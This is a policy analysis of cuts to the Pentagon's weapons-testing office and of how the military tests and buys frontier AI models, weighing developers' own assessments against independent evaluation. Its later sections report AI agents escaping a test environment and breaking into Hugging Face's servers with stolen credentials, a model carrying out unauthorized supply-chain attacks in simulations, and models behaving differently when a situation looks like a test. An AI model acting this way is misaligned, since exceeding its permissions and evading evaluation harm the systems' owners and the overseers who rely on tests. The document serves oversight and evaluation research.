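Published figures for the office's size differ because they measure different things. The figures below come from GAO, Hegseth's memo, Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

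| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | Civilian positions authorized before the order | GAO |
| 106 | Those positions that were filled | Breaking Defense |
| 94 | People in post before the order: 82 civilians and 12 military | A defense official, quoted by Defense News |
| 45 | The new limit: 30 civilians and 15 military | Hegseth's memo |
| 45 | Civilian positions in January 2026 | GAO |

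The initial cut was 76 percent of authorized civilian positions, or 52 percent if measured from the 94 people in post to the new limit of 45. The two counts of civilians in post differ (82 and 106), possibly because one includes civilians whom the services employed and lent to the office.

The two figures of 45 are a coincidence. Military Times reported that the office had regained 15 civilian positions by September 2025. That put it back above Hegseth's original civilian limit but still far below its earlier size.

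### GAO's review in June 2026

GAO examined the reorganization between January and June 2026 and published its findings on June 30. The changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some action officers had to cover programs in areas they did not know well, and GAO heard of particular gaps in electronic warfare.

The office's staffing recovered unevenly. According to GAO, the land warfare staff fell from 19 positions to 4 and had risen only to 5 by January 2026. The cyber program's staff fell from 10 to 5 and then rose to 9. The office also closed two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defense, and the other for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. It created new units for cyber and space.

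The loss of senior executives reduced the office's standing. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helped them in disputes with the services, and had provided continuity when Directors changed. More junior action officers took over as deputies while keeping responsibility for their own programs. The head of the office told GAO that he was working to turn the deputy positions into senior supervisory posts.

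The Institute for Defense Analyses manages the central store of test data, and when work on its contract stopped, the Director's staff lost access for about two months. This made it harder for the remaining action officers to take over their former colleagues' programs. Cuts to secure workspace also hampered their work on classified weapons. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needed its own data store.

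The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. It had held between 237 and 266 programs in each of the previous four years. Some programs left because they had finished testing, some because the Pentagon had canceled them or merged them with other programs, and some because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. The staff cuts therefore don't explain the whole decline, but a drop of 92 programs in a single year is hard to explain without them. Warren and Norcross asked the Pentagon how much the cuts had contributed, and whether the services or the defense industry had helped choose which programs to remove.

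POGO gives different totals, a fall from 251 programs to 152, based on the lists the office published. Classified programs missing from the public lists may explain part of the difference. The removals included several space and missile defense programs that might contribute to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025). The office also stopped overseeing operational testing of the Army's new rifle (POGO, *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*).

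The action officers warned GAO of a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. They had an interest in saying so, because the cuts were to their own office. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed, but such a fault would be hard for an auditor to find after one year because nobody would have recorded it. The staffing figures and the two months without data are firmer evidence that oversight weakened.

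### What Congress gave and what it asked for

Congress responded to the cuts with Section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. President Trump signed the act on December 18, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The amended law appears in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*.

Section 904 requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. It lets the Director hire federally funded research centers, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, to help plan tests, analyze data and draft reports, and it requires the Secretary to fund this work adequately. Norcross had proposed letting the office hire contractors. The section also gives the Director access to the services' approved test plans and strategies for independent review.

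These provisions set no minimum budget or staff size. The law already required "sufficient" professional staff when Hegseth made his cuts, and section 904 applies the same vague standard to the budget request. In its next request, for fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Responsible Statecraft. Congress can provide more than the Pentagon asks for, but it has to do so every year.

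The law also protects the Director much more than the Director's staff. A President who removes a Director must tell Congress why, but Hegseth could send all the office's senior executives home with a memo. The Director has a protected right to report bad results, but the law does much less to ensure that the office has enough people to find them. Congress could set a minimum staff size or reserve money for the office. A fixed number might become too high or too low as the Pentagon's programs changed, but the Secretary would find it harder to ignore than the current requirement for "sufficient" staff.

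Congress has also had trouble getting information about the cuts. A statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act directed the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing. As of May 2026, the office had not done so.

The same defense act gave the Director a new duty that may have the opposite effect. Since December 2025, section 1801 has required the Director to ensure that operational testing is "aligned with" and supports the objectives of the defense acquisition system. A month earlier, Hegseth had called speed of delivery the "organizing principle" of his plan to reform weapons buying.

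The duty resembles the proposal that failed a decade earlier but does not mention delays or costs. A Director could satisfy it by telling officials early that a weapon does not work, but a Secretary could use it to argue that a demanding test conflicts with rapid delivery. The law still makes the Director independent of the officials responsible for acquisition but does not specify how to settle such a dispute.

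Quade had already supported Hegseth's plan in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which is dated March, after the legal deadline of January 31. He wanted to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. He also wrote that the office had kept its objectivity and independence. Supporting the plan did not stop the office from criticizing individual weapons in the report, including the T-7A trainer.

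### The reports leave the public website

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Amy Henninger, by then the Director, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The Pentagon moved the reports to a secure network that requires a Common Access Card, an identity card for military personnel and other authorized users.

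The Pentagon explained that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine scattered, unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, but removing the links gave little protection. POGO found that the files still opened on August 17 for anyone who knew their addresses, and it published its own archive. Foreign governments had also had years to copy the older reports.

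The removal may have been illegal. The Director must give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report with no other restrictions on sharing. POGO cites a separate law that requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website. It is not clear that a general security concern overrides either requirement, and the law already lets the Director put sensitive details in a restricted version.

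The Pentagon had limited access to test reports before. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it kept them off its public website, although people could still request printed copies. Tom Christie, the Director at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking behind withholding one report was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He favored putting the reports back online.

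In December 2021 the office announced that it would move some details into a restricted edition (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns*, 2021). Congress responded a year later by requiring an unrestricted edition.

The 2026 removal of the Director's reports mainly affects journalists, outside experts and voters, who use the reports to check what the Pentagon and Congress do with the findings. Congress can still receive the reports, so the removal does not recreate the problem of the early 1980s, when the Pentagon's data sheets left out bad results. Warren and Norcross asked the Pentagon to restore the reports and to answer their questions by August 26. A defense official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft would not say whether future reports would be available to the public.

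## How does the Pentagon test the frontier AI models it buys?

Developers test a frontier model before they release it, and the Pentagon may test the military system that uses it. But no weapons-testing law requires an independent field trial just because the Pentagon buys access to a model. The Director's manual on testing AI also leaves out generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Secretary Hegseth wants the military to have the newest models within a month of their public release.

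### Thirty days from public release

In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial models, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth set out a wider plan in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). He wanted all three million civilian and military personnel to have access to leading models at every level of classification.

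Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, to agree on a schedule with vendors so that the military could deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release". He made this a "primary procurement criterion". Officials may still hold back a model they distrust, but they have little time to evaluate each one, and the same 30 days must also cover security checks and installation.

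The strategy also promised to eliminate "blockers" to several kinds of work, including test and evaluation. In a speech, Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Taken literally, the promise was to remove obstacles to testing, not the tests themselves. But Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The board could use that power to get testers their data sooner, or to let a program skip a test.

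The military has already used a frontier model in war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. The command accessed Claude through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform.

On May 1, after a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon expanded the list of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each of the eight released four models a year, testers would face a new one about every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption and think many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago, but they criticize the Pentagon for not adding enough evaluation staff or facilities to match.

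The dispute with Anthropic is also relevant to testing. In January Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" terms to contracts for AI services. A company will probably focus its tests on the uses it expects and allows. If the military can use a model for anything lawful, it may need tests the developer never ran.

### The June memorandum

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. He gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. He also ordered them to make sure that their AI was "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Three provisions deal with how they might check this:

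- **Test methods:** The Secretary of War, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.
- **Test range:** Several officials had 90 days to plan new computing facilities. Their plan should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.
- **Changes to a model:** Agencies must use contract clauses or other means to prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

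The rule on changes could help testers a lot, because it gives the government a natural time to repeat its tests. Without it, a company could update a model and make earlier test results obsolete. But Trump did not define a "material" change, and an update the developer considers small might greatly affect a unit that relies on the model.

The test methods may never become public. Other White House officials have to review them first, and the memorandum allows for classified versions.

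The January strategy set the 30-day target for deploying new models, which Kane and Chaudhry attribute to the memorandum and criticize. The memorandum assigns named officials to write test methods and a joint strategy for assurance, though Kane and Chaudhry fault it for not naming an office responsible for assurance. They are right that it directs no money to this work. It also does not specify who must check a model before the military starts using it.

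### Testing the model and testing the system

A model is only one part of a military system. When Central Command used Claude to suggest targets, the results also depended on Palantir's software, the intelligence reports that went into it, and the people who reviewed the suggestions. Anthropic could test Claude thoroughly and still not know how well all of these worked together.

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which the Director's office issued in December 2024, calls for tests of both the model and the complete system. The items it lists for testing the model alone are optional, but a test of the complete system must cover how the model interacts with its users, the consequences of its errors, and any change in its behavior when engineers compress it to run on different hardware.

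A more accurate model can lead to more errors overall if people check its work less carefully. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets and gets 50 wrong. Analysts check each target carefully and catch 40 of the mistakes, so 10 wrong targets get through. An updated model gets only 30 wrong, but the analysts have come to trust it and check its work quickly. They catch only 10 of the mistakes, so 20 wrong targets get through. The updated model would score higher in a test of the model alone, even though the model and analysts together make twice as many errors.

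Kane and Chaudhry warn of this kind of misplaced trust, known as automation bias. They think generative models are especially likely to cause it because the models' recommendations are so fluent. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to measure whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent harm.

### The Director's manual leaves out generative AI

The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, which trains AI through trial and reward. The Director's office focused on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, because it considered its test procedures the most mature. The office planned to update the manual when procedures for the other kinds of AI had matured.

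The update had not appeared by late February 2026. *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's list of official manuals, includes a manual dated February 25 but still shows the original version of the AI manual. The 2025 cuts to the Director's office probably contributed to the delay.

Some of the manual's procedures would be difficult to apply to a frontier model anyway. The manual divides the data for building and testing a model into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, adjust it using the second, and share the third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth to themselves and include unfamiliar situations and faulty inputs in it. No example in the fourth set may appear in the other three, so the developer cannot prepare the model for it.

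If a company trains a model to recognize tanks in photographs, testers can compare their secret test photographs with the company's training set and remove any duplicates. They can't easily do this with a frontier model, because its training data is enormous and the developer may not tell them what it contains.

The manual advises testers to help write contracts that give them access to the developer's training data and methods and to the finished model's parameters. A company that builds a tank recognizer for the Army might agree to this, but a frontier developer would probably refuse, because these are among its most valuable trade secrets and the Pentagon is only one of its many customers.

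Testers can still run an operational test of a system that contains a generative model, since the Pentagon's general 2024 instruction on operational testing covers many kinds of acquisition programs. But they would have to work out for themselves how to handle a model that may answer the same question differently each time.

### Who tests what?

Several organizations could test a frontier model or a system that uses it:

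- **The developer** tests the model before release and usually publishes the results in a system card. It generally cannot test the model with the military's classified data or in a realistic military operation.
- **The CDAO** issues guidance and recommends methods for testing AI. In January Hegseth also gave it 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", by which he meant truthful answers without ideological tuning.
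- **Developmental testers** check a military system as engineers build it. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) to help them.
- **The service operational test agencies** can run field trials of the complete system with ordinary troops.
- **The Director** reviews the test plans for systems on the oversight list and can evaluate the results independently.
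- **The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)**, a civilian agency, announced a platform for evaluating AI in July 2026. It will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

NIST could tell the Pentagon something about a model's general abilities without relying on the developer's word. But it would not test Maven with Central Command's analysts, so its results could not replace a field trial.

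Neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum mentions NIST or the Director, or names an official who must review a model's test results before troops start using it. The strategy applies the phrase "primary procurement criterion" for models only to the 30-day schedule and objectivity. Officials can also consider reliability, but Hegseth did not give it the same priority.

The Pentagon could learn from its own contracts which terms give testers the access they need. But GAO reported in 2026 that defense officials were not prepared to collect lessons from AI purchases, including those about testing requirements, because their policies did not require it. An office negotiating with its first AI vendor may therefore repeat another office's mistake.

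### Do the weapons-testing laws apply?

The strictest testing laws apply to major defense acquisition programs, and a subscription to a model doesn't easily fit that category. The Pentagon might spend enough on AI to pass the cost threshold for a major program, but if different offices buy access from eight vendors, their spending may never count as a single program.

Buying a model by subscription also involves no obvious production decision. The law makes the Army wait for the Director's report before deciding whether to build 46,000 more of the hypothetical radios, but a software company can give a model to another 46,000 soldiers by opening more accounts. Officials could treat the move from a small trial to general use as a similar decision, but the law refers to production.

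| Requirement | Source | Does it cover a model bought as a service? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test and Director's report before full production | Law | Probably not, unless the model is part of a major program with a production decision |
| Live-fire tests | Law | No, because they concern the effects of munitions on vehicles, aircraft and other targets |
| 2024 instruction on operational testing | Pentagon policy | Only if the model is part of an acquisition program |
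| The Director's manual on AI | Pentagon policy | No, because it excludes generative AI |

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the two laws, but it can waive requirements that come only from Pentagon policy. Testing of a system built on a frontier model may therefore depend mainly on rules the board can waive. For systems on the oversight list, the AI manual lets the Director approve exceptions. Hegseth's strategy does not explain what happens if the board wants to waive a rule and the Director objects.

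The Director could still choose to oversee such a system. DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2025 gives three criteria for the oversight list: high cost, strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, and a role in providing or enabling a critical capability in war. A system that helps choose targets could meet the second and third criteria even if it was cheap. The office also has experience with software that is not a weapon, since the same report covers systems for health records, accounting and Army pay.

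The report has no article on a frontier model, GenAI.mil or Maven, partly because it covers the year that ended in September 2025, before GenAI.mil launched. That year the office did complete a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

A large new AI program might also fall under the alternative pathway that Congress created in December 2025. Even without a mandatory operational test, that pathway would give the Director access to raw test data. This would be an advantage over an ordinary subscription, for which the law provides no similar access.

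Congress added some AI-specific requirements in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper by the Navy officer Courtney, they cover cybersecurity frameworks for AI, cross-functional assessment teams and "sandboxes", which are isolated environments for trying out AI. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these requirements because they are set by law.

### Three people for ten jobs

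The Pentagon calls its work to make AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was set up to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to reduce regulatory barriers. As of February 2026, the Pentagon had filled only three of the division's ten authorized positions, according to an account of a GAO review (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

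GAO published the review, *Artificial Intelligence*, on October 14, 2026. Defense officials told the auditors that the department had 378 uses of AI in February. The services and defense agencies have to do most of the work on their own systems, so the ratio of 126 uses to each of those three people overstates the problem. The vacancies don't show that any particular model went untested, but they left the central office with few people to help when a service did not know how to test something new.

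The Responsible AI Working Council, the main forum for sharing such knowledge, has no charter and did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary of the review. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. During the gap, the Air Force was building its own system for governing AI and had trouble learning what other parts of the department were doing.

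GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's responsibilities, decide how often it should meet, and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendations.

The CDAO also moved closer to the people developing new technology in August 2025, when it stopped reporting to the Deputy Secretary of Defense and began reporting to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Under Secretary also oversees the developmental testing office and runs the Barrier Removal Board. Operational testing was in a similar position until 1983. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation remains outside this chain of command but has no assigned part in the 30-day process.

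### The case for speed

Hegseth argued that military AI is a race and that the United States could lose its lead by moving slowly. In the January strategy he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend.

Part of this argument is strong. A model that spent even one year in testing could be several versions out of date. A newer version might also be more reliable, so a delay meant to protect soldiers could leave them with a worse tool. The military may also be able to reverse a bad update within hours, which it can't do with a badly designed tank.

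Hegseth also wanted "continuous field experimentation", with operators trying new AI and reporting back within days. Like operational testing, this involves real users and real tasks, and a few weeks of it might reveal more about a targeting system than months of laboratory tests.

But the strategy measures success largely by speed, usage and "mission impact". People may use a tool heavily because they like it or have to, even if its answers are wrong. The analysts in the targeting example would have used the new model happily while missing more of its mistakes. Good measures of mission impact could reveal this problem, but the CDAO, which has to design them, is also responsible for getting models into use quickly.

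Early results are hard to judge. Hegseth wanted seven leading AI projects, including GenAI.mil, to hold their first demonstrations with users within six months. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed that deadline in July and made no statement about the projects' status. But the CDAO claims on its website that one of the seven, Swarm Forge, took new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days. Another, Agent Network, is due to deploy its first AI agents for targeting within a year of starting.

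Testing can also make adoption faster. According to GAO, the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI treats trust as a way to overcome users' hesitation. Kane and Chaudhry similarly argue that soldiers will work around a system if nobody has identified how it fails.

Hegseth compared the two risks without estimating either, and which is greater probably depends on the task. Someone can correct a poor memo drafted by a model, but restoring the previous version of a targeting model would not undo a strike on the wrong building.

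## Does the precedent count against relying on AI developers' own assessments?

The history of weapons testing is a good reason not to let a developer's own assessment, usually found in a system card or risk report, settle whether a frontier model is ready for military use. But it gives little reason to ignore that assessment. The results of the few outside checks discussed below have mostly matched the developers' own.

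### Who has made the comparison?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has come closest to making the comparison in print. After the 2025 cuts to the Director's office and the CDAO's award of four contracts for frontier models, she told DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site, that the Pentagon was signaling faster adoption "without the rigorous processes that have existed since the 1980s". She also said independent assessment of companies' claims had "always" been a core requirement for military systems. That overstates the requirement, because the Pentagon often did without such assessment in the 1960s and the strictest rules still cover only major programs.

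Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan make a looser comparison in *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. They argue that a military would never field a fighter jet without rigorous flight tests, and should not trust its decisions to untested algorithms. This supports testing, but not independent testing in particular, since a jet's manufacturer can run flight tests too.

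Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) bases its proposal on the Pentagon's testing methods. Apollo, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, wants developmental testers to look for such behavior first, under controlled conditions. Operational testers would then repeat the tests in realistic settings, starting with unclassified information and low stakes, and report any worrying behavior back to the developmental testers.

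None of these writers argues step by step from the reforms of 1970 and 1983 to frontier AI. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction:

1. The seller gains from a good result.
2. Whoever chooses the test conditions and the pass mark can shape the result without falsifying anything.
3. The office buying the system also wants to go ahead.
4. So the person making the decision needs a judgment from someone who answers to neither the seller nor the buying office.

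### The seller's interest

A frontier developer gains when its model does well, because good results attract customers and investors. But the defense history is weaker evidence against relying on developers' own assessments than people tend to assume. Companies promised too much in the 1960s, yet Conahan did not attribute any of the failures he described in 1983 to a contractor's data.

A developer also has a lot to lose from a bad release. OpenAI dropped its planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

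This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on its own bad results. It is only one case, though, and OpenAI both ran the tests and set the standard for passing them. Outsiders can't tell how many models with similar faults have met a developer's standard.

Commercial pressure also works best for correcting faults that ordinary customers notice. Lawyers will soon complain if a model invents legal citations, but if it misreads garbled radio intercepts, only a few people with security clearances may ever find out, and they may not be allowed to tell the company.

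### Choosing the conditions and the pass mark

Suppose a developer tests how well its model summarizes intelligence material. The model gets 4 percent of 900 clean English documents wrong, and 30 percent of 100 garbled intercepts. The developer reports 66 errors in 1,000 summaries, or 6.6 percent, well within its 10 percent limit. But for a unit whose documents are 70 percent garbled intercepts, the error rate would be about 22 percent.

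A model's measured success rate also depends on how testers count attempts. If a model solves a task on 70 percent of independent attempts, it will succeed at least once in three attempts about 97 percent of the time. Both figures are correct, but the higher one doesn't help an analyst who can't tell which of the three answers is right.

Honest developers will tend to choose test conditions that suit their commercial customers. Jensen and Atalan found that the number of benchmarking studies of language models grew from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025, but only about 2 percent dealt with defense. Most of those covered text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. They used a simple search of one preprint repository, so the share is a rough estimate.

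Pass marks can leave just as much room for judgment. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many" and how secure a "hardened" one must be.

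A defender of self-assessment could reply that AI developers are more open than the weapons makers of the 1960s. Developers publish many of their results, and outsiders can often repeat a test on the public version of a model, which nobody outside the program could do with a C-5A.

That openness helps, but outsiders can repeat only the tests they know about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Outsiders also can't repeat a test that needs classified data.

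Apollo Research recommends that government agencies decide before testing what results they expect, then compare the actual results with those expectations. The developer would then no longer set the pass mark, although the agency could still set it too low.

### The buyer's interest

The third premise has the most historical support. In Conahan's cases, the services and the Pentagon went ahead despite bad results or kept the results from Congress. Hegseth's 30-day target and his Barrier Removal Board create similar pressure today. Kane and Chaudhry describe a "political mandate" for rapid adoption.

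There are two good objections. First, the Pentagon can choose among eight vendors, so it can drop a bad model much more easily than the Air Force could have dropped Lockheed. Competition should make officials less attached to any one model, but it does less to weaken their attachment to the 30-day target, which applies whichever vendor they choose.

The second objection is that the Pentagon is already looking for its own evidence. Military Times (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was seeking a system to test new models against "mission-specific benchmarks" as companies released them. The Pentagon also wanted to check how well people and AI worked together. This suggests that officials do not simply trust their vendors.

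The system's usefulness will depend on who writes the benchmarks and who sees the results. If the office responsible for meeting the 30-day target controls both, the testing will be subject to the Pentagon's own interest instead of the seller's.

The buyer may even be less cautious than the seller, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use. An evaluator with no ties to Anthropic would still not be fully independent if they worked for the office that wanted fewer limits.

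### How well have developers' assessments held up?

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, but none severely undermined the main claims in the company's own risk report (METR 2026).

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also considered its test results support for OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that level. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

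The institute tested the models with safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get the models to do, or how they would perform against active defenders.

A private evaluator's results were more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 percent of hard challenges that involved finding unknown flaws in real systems, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. These results are consistent with the British result because finding unknown flaws is only one of the two ways to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level.

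These checks support OpenAI's honesty about a dangerous ability, which is different from honesty about an unreliable product. A "Critical" rating brings scrutiny and extra safeguards, but it also signals that the model is capable, and a military buyer looking for a cyber weapon might see it as a recommendation. OpenAI would have less to gain from announcing that a model often misreads intelligence reports.

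Outside tests can also reveal behavior that a buyer would want to know about. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software or services that a target relies on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The finding would matter to an office planning to give the model access to military software, though it does not show that OpenAI concealed anything.

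An accurate assessment can also go out of date when a company changes its model. Khlaaf pointed to xAI's Grok, which praised Hitler in 2025 after the company changed the model's instructions.

### Outside evaluators need access

METR and AISI need a developer's cooperation to examine private systems or remove a model's safeguards, whereas the Director has a legal right to the Pentagon records the job requires.

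In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. METR had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but the company invited it back twice to review more data and run more experiments. METR published a detailed report in late August.

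In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. The three accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

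The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited. But an evaluator relies on employees to explain where the problems are, and employees who fear for their jobs may say less, whether or not the fear is justified.

Access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can also help. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI center, said in DefenseScoop's article that the government could do much more with the weights than with ordinary access. For example, testers could run the model on their own computers without showing the developer their questions.

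### Is an independent evaluator enough?

An independent evaluator can still run a bad test. Conahan told the Senate about a 1982 report by the Pentagon's inspector general on the Air Force's independent tests of electronic warfare systems costing $9.5 billion. The tests could not give valid results because the criteria were incomplete, the facilities and equipment were inadequate, and the tests were too short and narrow.

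A government office could make the same mistakes with AI, especially if it could not hire people who understood frontier models. AISI's work shows that a government body can build demanding tests, at least for cyberattacks. It designed its series of harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Testing a targeting system would require different skills, and evaluators would have to account for models that behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

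The fourth step of the argument should therefore say that the decision-maker needs an evaluator who is independent of both sides and also has the skills, equipment and access to run a good test. If an independent evaluator lacks them, the decision-maker may learn more from a developer's careful assessment than from a poor independent one.

### Reject it, use it or rely on it?

When a mistake would be dangerous or hard to reverse, the weapons precedent supports the Pentagon using a developer's assessment as one piece of evidence, rather than rejecting it or accepting it as enough.

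The precedent does not support rejecting developers' own assessments. Contractors never stopped running developmental tests, and the Pentagon tells its operational testers to use the results as much as they can. A developer can also study early versions of a model that outsiders never see, so rejecting its evidence would discard information that nobody else has.

Accepting a developer's own assessment as sufficient would go against the rules for major weapons, which do not let officials replace the field test with computer models and documents alone. A system card is better evidence than a design document because it reports real tests, but those tests usually cover only the AI model by itself.

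Evaluators who use a developer's own assessment as one piece of evidence have to check it, as they would check a contractor's data. But if OpenAI decides that a model is too unsafe to release, the Pentagon can decline to use it without verifying that judgment independently.

Congress never required the Director to report on every purchase, and the developer's assessment may well be enough for low-stakes work, where an office can stop using a poor model.

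### Disclosure, liability and private auditors

A government test office can provide an independent judgment, but it may struggle to keep up with new models, and a Secretary can cut its staff with a memo. There are three main alternatives.

**Disclosure** is the cheapest option. If companies had to publish their test methods and results, rivals, researchers and journalists could look for mistakes, and every customer would benefit. But the Pentagon's data sheets for Congress were also a form of disclosure, and GAO found their omissions because it could compare them with the testers' findings. To find omissions in a developer's disclosures, someone would need similar access to its unpublished results.

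**Liability** would give developers a financial reason to test well, without officials having to specify each test. Insurers might also want evidence of a model's safety before covering it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require frontier developers bidding for public contracts to have explicit insurance for AI risks.

Liability works less well for military uses. After a strike on the wrong building, the evidence might be classified, and the developer could blame the intelligence, another company's software or the analyst who approved the target. Like the C-5A's guarantee, liability would also do little about a fault that nobody had found. It could compensate victims for some of the harm afterward, but an official deciding whether to use the model needs to know about the fault beforehand.

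Private auditors are the strongest alternative. Brundage and colleagues want them to examine a company's models, security and internal decisions, using confidential records and interviews with staff. They argue that this would avoid relying on companies to assess themselves, or relying entirely on governments to have enough expertise and speed. A good audit could also serve many customers at once, unlike a military field trial, which would mainly help the military.

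The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. The paper calls for the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more access to confidential information. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

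Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organizations could benefit from a larger market for audits. But the paper openly discusses how an audit can go wrong. Developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. A company that pays its own auditor can also look for a lenient one.

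To prevent this, they recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and new ways of paying for audits. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The conflicts of interest among the Director's advisers in the 1980s are a reason for such precautions.

An audit, like NIST's evaluations, could not replace a field trial of the complete system. But if the Pentagon required audits in its contracts, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, its testers could spend more time on field trials.

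The Pentagon would also have to decide who pays the auditor. An auditor paid by the developer might want to please the developer, and one paid by the CDAO might want to please an office with a 30-day target. The Pentagon could reduce both risks by paying from a budget the CDAO does not control and sending the full report to the Director.

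## Where does the comparison with weapons fail?

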